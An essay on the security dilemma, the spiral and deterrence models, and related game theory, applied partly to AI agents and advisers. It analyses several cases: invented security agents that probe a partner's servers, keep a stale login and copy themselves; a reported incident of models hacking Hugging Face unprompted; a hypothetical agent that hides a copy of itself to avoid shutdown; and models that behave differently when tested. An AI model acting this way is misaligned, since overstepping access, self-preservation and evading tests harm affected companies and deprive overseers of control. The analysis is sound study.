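# The spiral model and misread intentions in security dilemmas between AI systems

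## The security dilemma and what it could mean for AI systems

A security dilemma arises when the steps one side takes to protect itself make another side less safe. The term comes from the study of international politics, where the standard example is an arms race between states that would both have preferred to leave things as they were. One state buys warships to guard its trade. Its neighbour can see the ships but not the reasons for them, so it buys warships too. Both have spent a great deal of money and neither is safer. Scholars have applied the idea to the crisis of 1914, the Cold War and ethnic wars. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies it to the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence and, more unusually, to relations between humans and an AI system with its own goals.

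### How the dilemma arises

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) began *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* with the fact that states have no government above them, and used a story from Rousseau to explain why this matters. A group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at his post. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others go hungry. All the hunters want the same thing, but each will stay only as long as he expects the others to stay, and a hunter who voices his doubts gives the others a reason to leave first. An authority that could punish deserters would solve the problem, but states have none. Governments also cannot bind their successors, and a neighbour that is content today may have different leaders in ten years.

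Inside a country, people can usually make themselves safer without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. This is harder with navies. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast, stop any trade and cut off any colony. When Germany began to build a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that the two navies were not comparable, because a superior German fleet would expose Britain to the German army, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, since the German fleet was directed against Britain, but the British tended to forget that their own fleet could already attack German trade and colonies.

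It is easier to count a state's ships than to know what they are for. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) distinguishes two reasons for this. First, weapons are ambiguous. A shield can protect an attacker as well as a defender, which is why Russian and Chinese planners have never taken much comfort from American missile defences. Second, nobody can fully know another person's mind, especially when governments keep secrets and sometimes try to deceive. How well anyone can tell offence from defence in practice is itself disputed.

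The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. He argued that groups living without a higher authority fear attack, so they gather power to escape the power of others, which frightens the others into doing the same. The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a very similar idea at about the same time. Booth and Wheeler point out that Herz thought fear built a structure of conflict between groups, whereas Butterfield blamed a failure of imagination, because people who know they mean no harm cannot see how their own precautions look to the other side. According to *`To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming the suspicion.

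Jervis came later and had by far the larger audience. In an essay for H-Diplo/ISSF's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), Booth and Wheeler recall an American scholar who admitted at a conference that he had always thought Jervis invented the security dilemma. Jervis added psychology to the existing idea and contrasted two accounts of how conflict grows: a spiral model, in which peaceable states misread each other, and a deterrence model, in which an aggressor doubts the other side's resolve.

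### Whether both sides have to be innocent

Scholars disagree about whether a security dilemma can exist when one of the two states really is out to take something. Jervis's definition does not mention intentions. It requires only that the means one state uses to make itself secure reduce the security of others. Tang (2010), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, draws on a conceptual analysis he published in 2009 and argues that there is no security dilemma if either side has malign intentions, however badly relations go. His example is the early Cold War. Relations between Washington and Moscow steadily worsened between about 1944 and 1948, which he considers a classic spiral, but he sees no security dilemma there because Stalin's Soviet Union was a malign state.

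Tang's argument depends on a distinction between motives and intentions. Motives are preferences over goals, and Tang holds that every state wants power. Intentions are preferences over ways of pursuing those goals. A malign state seeks power by deliberately threatening others, while a benign state seeks it without doing so.

Others differ on what counts as a security dilemma. Booth and Wheeler locate the dilemma in the decision-maker's uncertainty. A government must first interpret what a rival is doing and then choose between deterring and reassuring it. Once the government decides, rightly or wrongly, that the rival is a threat, the dilemma is over and the government faces a "strategic challenge" instead. Tang thinks that they have seriously misunderstood the concept. Unlike Tang, Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, holds that great powers are always under the security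 dilemma, which almost invariably makes them compete.

Much of this dispute is about a label, but one part of it matters for AI. In Tang's usage, whether a situation counts as a security dilemma depends on the parties' intentions, and the parties do not know each other's intentions at the time. He grants that it is hard to tell what a leader really thinks in the moment, but treats this as a separate issue. With AI systems, the problem is hard to set aside. As Rendall and colleagues point out, training rewards a system for its behaviour, the reasons for that behaviour remain largely unknown, and many different goals could produce it. Jervis's wider definition lets an observer recognise a security dilemma before anyone has settled what the parties want.

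Tang's concern can then be kept as a distinction between two kinds of actor. A security seeker wants safety and would keep the peace if it trusted the other side. An expansionist would take a hostile action even against a peaceful rival. Critics of this kind of division have long raised the awkward case of a state that believes it can be safe only by expanding. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour complaining that every few years the generals found new territory to hold in order to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India. By the definition above, a state that would seize such territory from a peaceful neighbour is an expansionist, however frightened it is. Tang would agree, since he rejects the notion of "defensive" expansion. Jervis drew the line less sharply, allowing that a state could be a security seeker on one issue and greedy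 on another, as both superpowers arguably were.

In all of these versions, a capability build-up alarms rivals. A build-up is growth in what an actor could do to others, for example through more arms, computing power, tools or access. It doesn't by itself establish what the actor intends to do.

### Language models, agents and prompts

Most of the AI systems discussed here run on language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A prompt is the text someone gives the model to work from. A model on its own only produces text. It becomes part of an AI agent when other software turns that text into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeds back the results so the model can choose the next step toward its goal. An agent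 may take hundreds of these steps without a person watching.

Researchers can also experiment on a model by describing a situation in the prompt, recording what it chooses, then changing one detail and comparing the results over many runs. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for example, put GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini through simulated nuclear crises and compared each model's predictions with what its opponent then did. At one point a model wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as preparations for a first strike, "creating a classic security dilemma spiral". Models were presumably trained on a lot of writing about the Cold War, so the remark is weak evidence about how they would behave in such a spiral. These experiments are also limited because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and, as Rendall and colleagues note, sometimes adjust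 their behaviour.

### AI agents working for rival owners

Alder and Birch are two invented companies. Alder ships freight, Birch runs warehouses, and their computers exchange orders all day. Each company has put an AI agent in charge of its network security, with a prompt that amounts to "keep intruders out". An intruder might reach Alder through Birch, so Alder's agent scans Birch's servers for weak spots. It finds an old login that still works and keeps it so it can check again next week. Birch's agent now sees an unknown program looking for a way in, as an intruder would, and it can't see the prompt Alder's agent was given. So it starts probing Alder's servers to find out what it is dealing with, and requests enough computing power to run twenty copies of itself.

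Each agent has built up a list of the other's weaknesses, a working login, some cyber tools, rented computing power and copies of itself, all of which would help in a break-in. Only the copies lack a close military counterpart, since a shipyard needs years to build a second battleship and software can duplicate itself in moments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can spread the huge cost of training one system over millions of instances. As with Balfour's gateways, the defenses also moved outward, and Alder's agent went from guarding Alder's network to holding a key to Birch's.

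Neither agent has malfunctioned, and each does roughly what its owner asked. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own user or company does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. Alder and Birch are a milder case because their interests hardly diverge.

Unlike states, AI agents have authorities above them. Their managers can telephone each other, and can turn to a contract, the police or the courts. But none of these may be able to act in time. Tang observes that anarchy can exist in fact where a central authority has collapsed, and something similar happens on a small scale when two agents probe each other at night while everyone responsible is asleep. Hammond and colleagues also describe the legal rules on agents' contractual obligations and on accountability for the harm they do as underdeveloped, and consider this problem most acute for agents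 with little or no human oversight.

Part of this story has a real precedent. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a security breach. Days later it emerged that OpenAI's models were responsible, as *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026) reported. According to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), OpenAI had been evaluating two advanced models, one of them unreleased, and they broke in without anyone directing them to. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, though he also called the episode "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026).

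The incident shows how little an intrusion reveals about its purpose. It was not a security dilemma, because the models were undergoing a test and had no network to defend. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the score that training teaches them to seek. Anyone at Hugging Face who had tried to decide whether a rival was attacking or defending itself out of fear would have been wrong either way. The incident ended calmly because the two companies could talk and one of them admitted responsibility.

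### AI systems with goals of their own

Suppose the only difference is that training has left Alder's agent with a goal that nobody intended, and that it can pursue only while it keeps running. The agent could now use the login at Birch to store a spare copy of itself, and Alder would have the most reason to worry.

Rendall and colleagues describe this conflict at the scale of whole societies. More resources, more power and a better chance of survival would help with almost any goal, so a capable system would have reason to acquire them even if it were neither conscious nor hostile. Its build-up could include copies spread across the internet, access to critical systems and stolen information to bargain with. Humans would build up too, through closer monitoring and more reliable ways of shutting the system down, which they would call safety work. Each improvement makes people safer but also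 makes the system less likely to achieve its goal. If humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI anticipates a shutdown, both may have an incentive to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

Having many copies could make an AI system less quick to react to threats, but it could also make others more afraid of it. Jervis thought that the harm an actor would suffer if exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that states can be somewhat patient because they are much harder to kill than people. A system that runs on one company's servers, with one off switch, is as vulnerable as a person. A system with thousands of copies is more like a state, and by Jervis's logic it could wait before reacting to an ambiguous threat. But Jervis also warned that an actor that becomes invulnerable by becoming powerful gives everyone else reason to be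 afraid, and this applies to AI systems too.

Researchers disagree about how likely such systems are. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Today a system's developer and its government have authority over it because they can inspect it, retrain it or switch it off. But they are also the other party to the dispute, and their authority lasts only as long as they can enforce it. In some places nobody can enforce it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which deals with wars outside the great-power rivalry, points to conflict zones where regulators may have no reliable information about a rogue system and where, even after someone has identified the danger, there may be nobody with the undisputed jurisdiction, physical access or safety needed to shut it down.

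### AI advisers reading a rival state

Birch's managers find the logs in the morning and ask a language model whether Alder is attacking them. The model has no network to protect and nothing to gain. Its only task is to interpret the evidence, and Booth and Wheeler think the security dilemma starts with interpretation.

Governments are beginning to use AI models as military advisers. Hammond and colleagues report that the company Palantir has built tools for military planning on language models and that the US Department of Defense has evaluated models for such work. An AI adviser would read satellite images, speeches and intelligence reports, and offer a view of what a rival state intends. It would have to judge the rival's build-up of familiar weapons, such as ships and missiles, and also of AI, including its chips, its data centres and the skill of its models at breaking into networks.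 Rendall and colleagues stress that AI capability, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that existing ways of measuring it are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same balance of power, reach opposite conclusions and go to war each expecting to win.

AI advisers might help, since Rendall and colleagues concede that AI could be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human judgement. They also allow that AI could help monitor arms agreements. But they cite a warning that systems trained partly on human data will carry over the biases of the states that build them.

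The government that consults the AI adviser has authority over it and can ignore its advice. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced legislation to require human oversight of decisions on nuclear strategy. But no authority exists above the two governments, and an official with a few minutes to decide and a confident assessment on the screen may not be much of a check on the adviser.

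## The deterrence model and the spiral model of escalation

An official or a language model advising a government on a rival's build-up can draw on Jervis's deterrence model or his spiral model, which lead to opposite policies. Jervis compared the two in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In *War and Misperception* (1988), he called the deterrence model the World War II model and the spiral model the World War I model, after the cases that inspired them, and conceded that neither war fits its model closely.

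### From peace to war

In the deterrence model, an expansionist state makes a demand, and a defender content with the status quo gives way in the hope of satisfying it. The expansionist concludes that the defender gave way out of fear, so it demands more. Eventually the defender decides it has conceded enough and threatens war. The expansionist doubts the threat, pushes further, and gets a war it did not expect. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching note on Jervis's chapter, this sequence requires two mistakes: the defender expects concessions to improve the expansionist's behaviour, and the expansionist expects the defender's final warning to be a bluff. The remedy is to be firm from the start, even over things of little value, because moderation may look like weakness.

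In the spiral model, A and B are security-seeking states with a quarrel small enough to settle. A tries to discourage B with a threat or a build-up. B, frightened or angry, arms in turn and becomes readier to use force. A decides that its threat was too mild and makes a stronger one, which B answers in the same way. The mistaken belief that a threat will make the other side behave better is enough to keep this going. Along with this belief, each side misreads the other's defensive moves as hostile. Concessions are safe in this model because neither state is looking for weakness to exploit, and an early one could stop the process.

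The two stories rest on different assumptions, several of which Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, spelled out.

| | Deterrence model | Spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival wants | To expand; the two sides have few interests in common | To be safe; the two sides could settle their differences |
| How the rival sees the defender | As a state content with things as they are | As a threat |
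| Effect of a concession | The rival doubts the defender's resolve and asks for more | The rival becomes less afraid |
| Effect of backing down on one issue | The defender's threats on other issues lose force | Threats on other issues keep most of their force |
| Error that leads to war | The rival underestimates the defender's resolve | Each side overestimates the other's hostility |
| Advice | Firmness | Conciliation |

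### How the right policy for one rival provokes another

Birch's managers face this choice on a small scale when they read their logs in the morning. They could lock Alder out and scan its servers, or they could call Alder and offer it a list of Birch's known weaknesses so that the two companies can fix them together. The list will help Alder if it is planning a break-in. But if Alder is only guarding its own network, the scans will look like preparations for an attack, and Alder's agent will have good reason to entrench itself further.

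The choice of approach hardly matters when a rival is so reasonable that either would work, or so determined that neither would. The teaching note focuses on the remaining cases, in which one approach works and the other makes things worse.

Firmness can be riskier than it looks. Jervis recounts an argument by Richard Perle, later a senior Pentagon official, who was describing the views of Senator Henry Jackson. Perle argued that if Americans were unsure of Soviet intentions, they should build up their arms, because they would need the weapons if the Russians turned out to be aggressive and would only have wasted some money if not. This leaves out the risk described by the spiral model, that a peaceful Soviet Union might have become hostile in response to the new weapons.

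Conciliation can also do lasting damage. A state that concedes territory, factories or raw materials gives its rival the means to take more. The rival may then want more simply because it can get things that were out of reach before.

For these reasons, Jervis thinks supporters of the two models mostly disagree about what particular states want. A person could consistently apply different models to different rivals, such as the deterrence model to Hitler's Germany and the spiral model to the Kaiser's, but would have to defend a judgement about what each state wanted.

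### The Anglo-German naval race

In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed laws to build a large battle fleet. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral behind them, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it. According to Jervis in *Deterrence and Perception*, the policy also rested on the assumption that Britain's conflicts with France and Russia were so deep that it would eventually have to seek an understanding with Germany and its allies. Instead Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and kept building more battleships than Germany. German leaders began to complain of encirclement. In 1909, amid public alarm about the pace of German building, Britain ordered eight battleships in a single programme.

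The race was clearly a spiral, in that each side's ships gave the other a reason to build more. Whether the spiral *model* explains it depends on what Germany wanted, which British officials argued about at the time. In a long 1907 memorandum, Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office argued that Germany was either aiming to dominate Europe or blundering about without a plan, and that Britain should stand firm in either case. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the ministry's senior official, replied that much of Germany's conduct had ordinary explanations and that Britain was not easy to live with either. To a foreigner reading the British newspapers, he wrote, the Empire must look like a giant with gouty fingers and toes stretched across the globe, screaming whenever anyone came near. Jervis thinks nobody can yet be sure whether the view that guided British policy was correct.

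Some historians hold that Germany wanted to expand and deliberately provoked war in 1914. Glaser observes that this alone would not refute the spiral model, because a state can want a war out of fear. Critics would also have to show that fear was not Germany's reason. Historians who take German fears seriously disagree about how well founded they were. Glaser cites Paul Kennedy on the faulty analysis behind Tirpitz's case for the fleet. If such analysis was typical, much of German leaders' insecurity came from their own poor reasoning. Glaser also cites Scott Sagan for the opposing view that Germany had strong strategic reasons for its policies, which would mean its leaders had real grounds for feeling insecure.

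Jervis suggests that whether Germany sought domination mattered less to Britain than one might expect. Even if it did not, it was powerful, restless and paranoid enough to be a menace, and Britain could not safely let it win another war in Europe. He also doubts that the misjudgements of July 1914 were decisive. Germany had hoped that Britain would stay neutral, but would probably have gone to war even if it had known better. He puts more weight on the governments' shared expectation of a short war, and thinks they would have preferred to make concessions if they had known that the fighting would last four years.

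### The appeasement of Hitler

Many British leaders in the 1930s believed that German hostility came largely from a fear of encirclement. Jervis mentions this as a rare case of a government allowing for another's fear, and attributes it partly to the lessons the British drew from the First World War. They in effect applied the spiral model's remedy when they accepted German troops in the Rhineland in 1936 and the annexation of Austria in March 1938. At Munich that September, Britain and France agreed that Hitler could have the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Six months later he occupied Prague, and in September 1939 he invaded Poland.

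According to the Hoover Institution, Hitler said after the Munich crisis, "I saw my enemies in Munich, and they are worms". He attacked Poland convinced that Britain and France would not intervene. On this reading, the case shows both mistakes described in the deterrence model, because the concession did not satisfy Hitler and the late warning did not convince him.

Jervis's own accounts of Hitler's expectations differ. In *Deterrence and Perception* he wrote that Hitler did expect Britain and France to fight in September 1939, but doubted that they would carry on once Poland had fallen. In the 1988 article he wrote that, in the summer of 1939, Hitler doubted whether Britain would fight at all. If the earlier account is right, a more convincing promise to declare war would not have addressed Hitler's doubt, which was about whether his enemies would keep fighting. Churchill seems to have understood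 this. In 1938 he told a German diplomat that a war, once started, would go on to the bitter end, and that one had to think about where everyone would be in its fourth year.

Jervis thinks war would have come even if Britain and France had been firm, which is a more serious problem for the deterrence model. Both sides preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, when they could have won fairly quickly and easily. Jervis remarks that almost the only account in which Hitler could have been deterred is A. J. P. Taylor's, which portrays him as an opportunist misled by Western acquiescence. People who cite Munich to show that firmness keeps the peace are therefore relying, usually without knowing it, on a rather mild view of Hitler.

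Doubts about Hitler's aims and fear of German bombing both contributed to appeasement. British planners overestimated the damage each ton of German bombs would do by a factor of 25, and they greatly exaggerated Germany's plans and capacity for bombing cities. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis calls this self-deterrence because the British frightened themselves far more than German policy frightened them.

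The "worms" remark is good evidence that one expansionist drew the conclusion the deterrence model predicts. It is less clear that this happens regularly. Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth, argues that a country's credibility in a crisis depends on its power and interests, not its past behaviour, so rivals will believe a threat that it can carry out and has an interest in carrying out, even if it has bluffed before. Jervis considers the question open, and points out that a retreat can make a state more dangerous to challenge. In 1975, just after its defeat in Indochina, the United States was eager to free a captured ship, the *Mayaguez*, by force to show that it would still defend its other interests.

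### Three ways to get a spiral

In *Three Types of Spirals*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera complains that Jervis never explicitly defined a spiral, and that research on the subject has suffered as a result. The term commonly refers to any self-reinforcing conflict. Van Evera classifies spirals by what drives them, and only some types require anyone to hold a mistaken belief.

In a tragic spiral, a government knows that its security measures will threaten its neighbours and expects them to respond with hostility. It goes ahead because it can find no other way to be safe, and the neighbours respond as it predicted. Better information would not help, because everyone already understands the situation. Van Evera prefers to call these "security dilemma" conflicts and to keep the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by error.

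Other spirals come from the belief that threats make people give in. Scholars call giving in to a threatening power, or joining it, *bandwagoning*, and resisting it *balancing*. States balance more often than they bandwagon, but some leaders believe the reverse. Van Evera's examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II, the Japanese leader Tojo and the American air force general Curtis LeMay. Such leaders threaten on purpose, and the target is right to feel threatened, but they wrongly expect it to give in. When it resists, they assume they were too gentle and threaten harder. Germany's plan to frighten Britain into an understanding by building battleships looks like an example.

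In the remaining type, a state harms another's interests without noticing. As American troops advanced through North Korea in 1950 towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, American leaders did not see that China had a vital interest in keeping them away. The secretary of state, Dean Acheson, said there was no danger of the Chinese intervening in self-defence, because they understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders could explain it only as unremitting hostility. Van Evera also puts the Kaiser in this group, for failing to see that Britain considered it vital that no single state dominate the continent.

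Van Evera uses "misperception" for the errors in both types. In the narrower sense of mistaking a defensive move for a hostile one, misperception is essential only to spirals of the Korean kind, where Americans took China's fear for malice. The remedy therefore depends on the type of spiral. Acheson needed someone to tell him how the advance looked from Beijing. Telling the Kaiser that his battleships frightened the British would have been useless, because he wanted to frighten them. He needed to learn that frightened countries look for allies. In a tragic spiral, a government would need a way to protect itself that did less harm to its neighbours.

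### Rivals who are both greedy and afraid

Glaser tried to fill a gap the two models share by asking separately whether a rival is greedy, meaning that it wants more than its safety requires, and whether it feels insecure. The deterrence model covers greedy states that feel secure, and the spiral model covers insecure states that are not greedy. The most important type they overlook is a state that is both greedy and insecure. Glaser says "greedy" where others say "expansionist" because insecure states may want to expand too. He treats both traits as matters of degree, so a rival can be slightly greedy and very insecure.

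Neither model's advice suits a rival that is both greedy and insecure. Concessions lead it to want more, while a threatening arms buildup makes it more insecure, and therefore less willing to compromise, more confrontational in crises, and with more reason to attack before its position gets worse. The defender needs to show resolve without adding to the rival's fear, so Glaser favours forces that can stop an invasion but would be of little use for launching one. However, the defender may be unable to afford a purely defensive posture, and the military benefits of competing are sometimes large enough to justify the ill will.

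Glaser also points out that such policies can affect the rival's domestic politics, in addition to the usual explanation that they change its leaders' opinion of the defender. A threatening build-up may help hard-liners win an argument against moderates, and restraint may help the moderates, even if nobody changes their mind about the defender.

A footnote in the article distinguishes the deterrence model from deterrence theory, although Jervis's own book called the model "deterrence theory." Deterrence theory is the general study of how threats can keep an adversary from acting. It takes little or no position on how greedy the adversary is, how it will interpret a concession, or whether backing down in one place weakens a threat elsewhere. The deterrence model takes a firm position on all three, drawn from one older body of work. Evidence that concessions often do no harm therefore weakens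 the model, but it does not show that threats fail to deter. A person can believe that nuclear weapons prevent invasions and still think that a particular rival is frightened and wants only security.

### Getting both patterns out of one game

If both models are sometimes right, a theory should explain when each is right. In *Deterrence Theory and the Spiral Model Revisited*, Zagare and Kilgour (1998) took up Jervis's complaint that neither camp discusses the conditions under which its theory fails. They used a single game to look for the conditions under which deterrence succeeds and those under which conflict escalates. Kilgour and Zagare (2007) later illustrated the game with numbers in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*.

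The game has two players, Challenger and Defender. Challenger can accept the status quo or make a demand. If Challenger makes a demand, Defender can concede, resist in kind or escalate. If Defender resists in kind, Challenger can stop there, which produces a limited conflict, or escalate. Defender must then back down or escalate too, and if it escalates, the result is an all-out conflict. The players fight only when there is doubt about what the other side would do. If they know each other's preferences exactly, Challenger either accepts the status quo or makes a demand and Defender concedes at once.

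In the 2007 example, Challenger values a conceded demand at 100, the status quo at 60 and a limited conflict at 40. Escalating is worth 45 if Defender then backs down, and 25 if Defender also escalates and Challenger is willing to fight an all-out conflict. Let *p* be Challenger's estimate of the probability that Defender would rather resist than concede. To keep the example simple, Kilgour and Zagare use the same *p* for the probability that Defender would rather fight an all-out conflict than back down, and treat the two preferences as independent.

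Suppose Challenger almost certainly can stomach all-out conflict, which is the special case in the 1998 article. Defender will then concede or resist in kind, and will not escalate first. Two calculations give the main results:

- If the conflict stays limited, making a demand is worth 40*p* + 100(1 − *p*). This is more than the status quo's 60 only when *p* is below two thirds. Above that, Challenger leaves things alone and deterrence succeeds.
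- Once Defender has resisted, escalating is worth 25*p* + 45(1 − *p*). This is more than the 40 from a limited conflict only when *p* is below one quarter.

Between one quarter and two thirds, Challenger makes its demand and stops if Defender resists. Below one quarter, Challenger may escalate even if Defender resists, because it thinks Defender is very weak. Usually Defender backs down, but sometimes Challenger has misjudged and an all-out conflict follows. The three ranges do not overlap, which matches the 1998 finding that the conditions for successful deterrence, limited conflict and escalated conflict are mutually exclusive.

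The prediction is less precise than these figures suggest, because the game has at least two patterns of rational play for any set of beliefs and doesn't determine which one the players will follow. It still supports Kilgour and Zagare's objection that spiral theorists treat escalation as nearly automatic, since players in the game choose whether to escalate and often don't. Kilgour and Zagare compare this with France backing down at Fashoda in 1898, when Britain unexpectedly resisted its move on the upper Nile, and with the Soviet withdrawal of missiles from Cuba in 1962.

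The game leaves out the situation that the spiral model describes. Challenger always prefers a conceded demand to the status quo, so it behaves like an expansionist. All-out conflict follows when Challenger underrates Defender's resolve, which is the error that the deterrence model describes. Kilgour and Zagare acknowledge that their game presumes a hostile relationship. Modeling two security seekers who cannot be sure of each other's intentions requires a game about mistrust.

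### What would show which model fits

Growing hostility is poor evidence for the spiral model. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened throughout the 1930s. The United States embargoed oil in 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis argues that the threats mostly revealed an existing conflict rather than creating one. Japan was willing to risk defeat to dominate China, and the United States was willing to fight to prevent it. Historians disagree in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that nobody wanted it and that Britain and France escalated a trivial quarrel while trying to resolve it. Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery in North America was at stake from the beginning.

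According to the MIT OpenCourseWare note, a more useful question is whether the rival has large aims beyond those it declares. Hitler had justified his earlier demands by the wish to unite Germans in one state, but that could not explain why his troops entered Prague in March 1939, since most people in the land he was taking were Czech. Evidence is seldom so clear, and in this case it came after Czechoslovakia had lost its border fortifications with the Sudetenland and could no longer defend itself. A concession can test a rival's aims with less risk if it adds nothing to the rival's strength.

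The best response also depends on how the rival sees itself. A rival that knows it is expansionist will assume that others know too, and will treat any concession as weakness. But the note also describes aggressors, such as the Kaiser's Germany, that forget each act of aggression as soon as it is over. To such a state, firmness looks like an unprovoked attack, so conciliation may be safer even though the state really is aggressive. Similarly, refusing a bad claim is more dangerous when the rival sincerely believes in it than when the rival is only seeing what it can get.

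Observers can make all of this evidence useless by deciding in advance what it will mean. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut his armed forces in the mid-1950s, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, still saw threatening motives behind the move. An observer who counts both cuts and increases as signs of hostility can learn nothing from either. Domsalla quotes Jervis's remedy in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, a set of study notes on Jervis's book. People debating a policy should ask what the adversary could do that they would accept as evidence against their own view, and how the adversary would respond to the policy if that view were wrong.

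Where the uncertainty remains, Jervis recommends a policy that will not fail disastrously if its assumptions are wrong. It would use both threats and promises, show a willingness to fight, and take the other side's interests seriously. He admits that this is hard and that neither officials nor scholars have fully worked out how to do it.

Governments have occasionally asked an adversary directly about its intentions. The United States asked Stalin shortly after the Second World War, and the British often discussed asking Hitler. Reading an adversary's private messages would be better. During the Eastern crisis of the 1870s, Disraeli's government greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions. The historian R. W. Seton-Watson thought that reading the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the most anti-Russian minister in the cabinet. But as Jervis points out, if the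 tsar had known that the British were reading his telegrams, he could have written them to deceive, and the ministers would have had no good reason to believe them.

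## Why a build-up can raise suspicion without any bias

Two states that make no errors of reasoning can still frighten each other into hostility, as the political scientist Andrew Kydd (1997) showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*. Jervis leaned toward the view that every spiral consists of mistakes like those Disraeli's ministers made about Russia. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) quotes his remark that, if the spiral theory is correct, this is partly because the people involved do not understand it. If every spiral did depend on such mistakes, better reasoning would be a cure, and a machine that reasoned well enough would be immune.

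### What an observer can infer from a build-up

In Kydd's model, each of two states is either a security seeker or an expansionist, which he calls greedy. Each first gathers intelligence about the other, which may be wrong, and becomes either trusting or fearful. Neither knows which the other has become. The states then decide whether to build weapons, and each can attack immediately or wait to see what the other has built.

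In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player would gain by departing alone. In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, expansionists build weapons because they hope to use them, fearful security seekers build them because they think they may have to use them, and only trusting security seekers do not build.

Suppose that out of a hundred possible rivals, 20 are expansionists, 20 are fearful security seekers and 60 are trusting security seekers. An observer's mistrust, meaning the probability it gives to a rival being expansionist, starts at 20%. Only the expansionists and the fearful security seekers would build weapons, and half of those 40 are expansionists, so an observer who sees new weapons is right to raise its mistrust to 50%. If the builder was in fact a fearful security seeker, it has now given its neighbour a good reason to be fearful too. A state that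 does not build shows itself to be a trusting security seeker, so mistrust of it falls to zero.

A build-up is evidence of hostile intent only if some peaceful states hold back. If every state built weapons regardless of its intentions, building them would not be a sign of hostility. This is one reason routine precautions alarm people less than unusual ones. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which arming is expensive and war is damaging, are especially likely to hold back to signal good will.

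A state that has already built up its arms cannot easily remove the suspicion by explaining itself, because an expansionist state would offer the same explanation. Kydd mentions an interview in which the Kaiser said Germany was building its navy against the Japanese. The interview only made relations with Britain worse.

### A game with one decision

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) reduces the security dilemma to a single choice, in which two players decide at the same time whether to act peacefully or strike. The table gives the payoffs to a security seeker.

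| | Rival is peaceful | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Security seeker is peaceful | 1 | −*l* |
| Security seeker strikes | *g* | 0 |

Suppose the two security agents at Alder and Birch could each now knock out the other's servers. Normal business is worth 1 to each of them and a fight is worth 0. An agent that holds back while the other strikes gets −*l*, where *l* is positive, because losing its servers without doing any damage in return is worse than a fight. An agent that strikes a peaceful neighbour gets *g*, which could be a decent result because the neighbour can no longer threaten it, but is always less than 1 for a security seeker. An expansionist strikes regardless of what it expects the other side to do.

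A security seeker therefore does best to keep the peace if the other player does, and to strike if the other strikes. If both players are security seekers and both know it, the game has two stable outcomes, mutual peace and mutual attack, and both players prefer peace. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's hunters. Each player will keep the peace if it is sure that the other will.

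In the prisoner's dilemma, *g* is greater than 1. Striking then gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so a player does better by striking even when it is certain that its rival will stay peaceful. Evidence of good intentions therefore doesn't help. The players need something that changes the payoffs, such as a contract with a heavy fine or future dealings that neither wants to lose. An expansionist has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the security dilemma is an assurance game in which each player fears that the other has those payoffs.

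Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, show that a small change in payoffs can turn one of these games into another. They give each player a hostility number, which is what that player gains or loses by choosing the hostile action, and keep the other payoffs fixed. If submitting to an attack is worse than fighting back, a player with a slightly negative number is in an assurance game, or stag hunt, and a player with a positive number is in a prisoner's dilemma. If fighting back is worse, a mildly hostile player is in a game of chicken and wants to strike only if the other side will give way. Baliga and Sjöström associate chicken with deterrence, because toughness makes the other side back down, and the stag hunt with spirals, because hostility provokes hostility in return.

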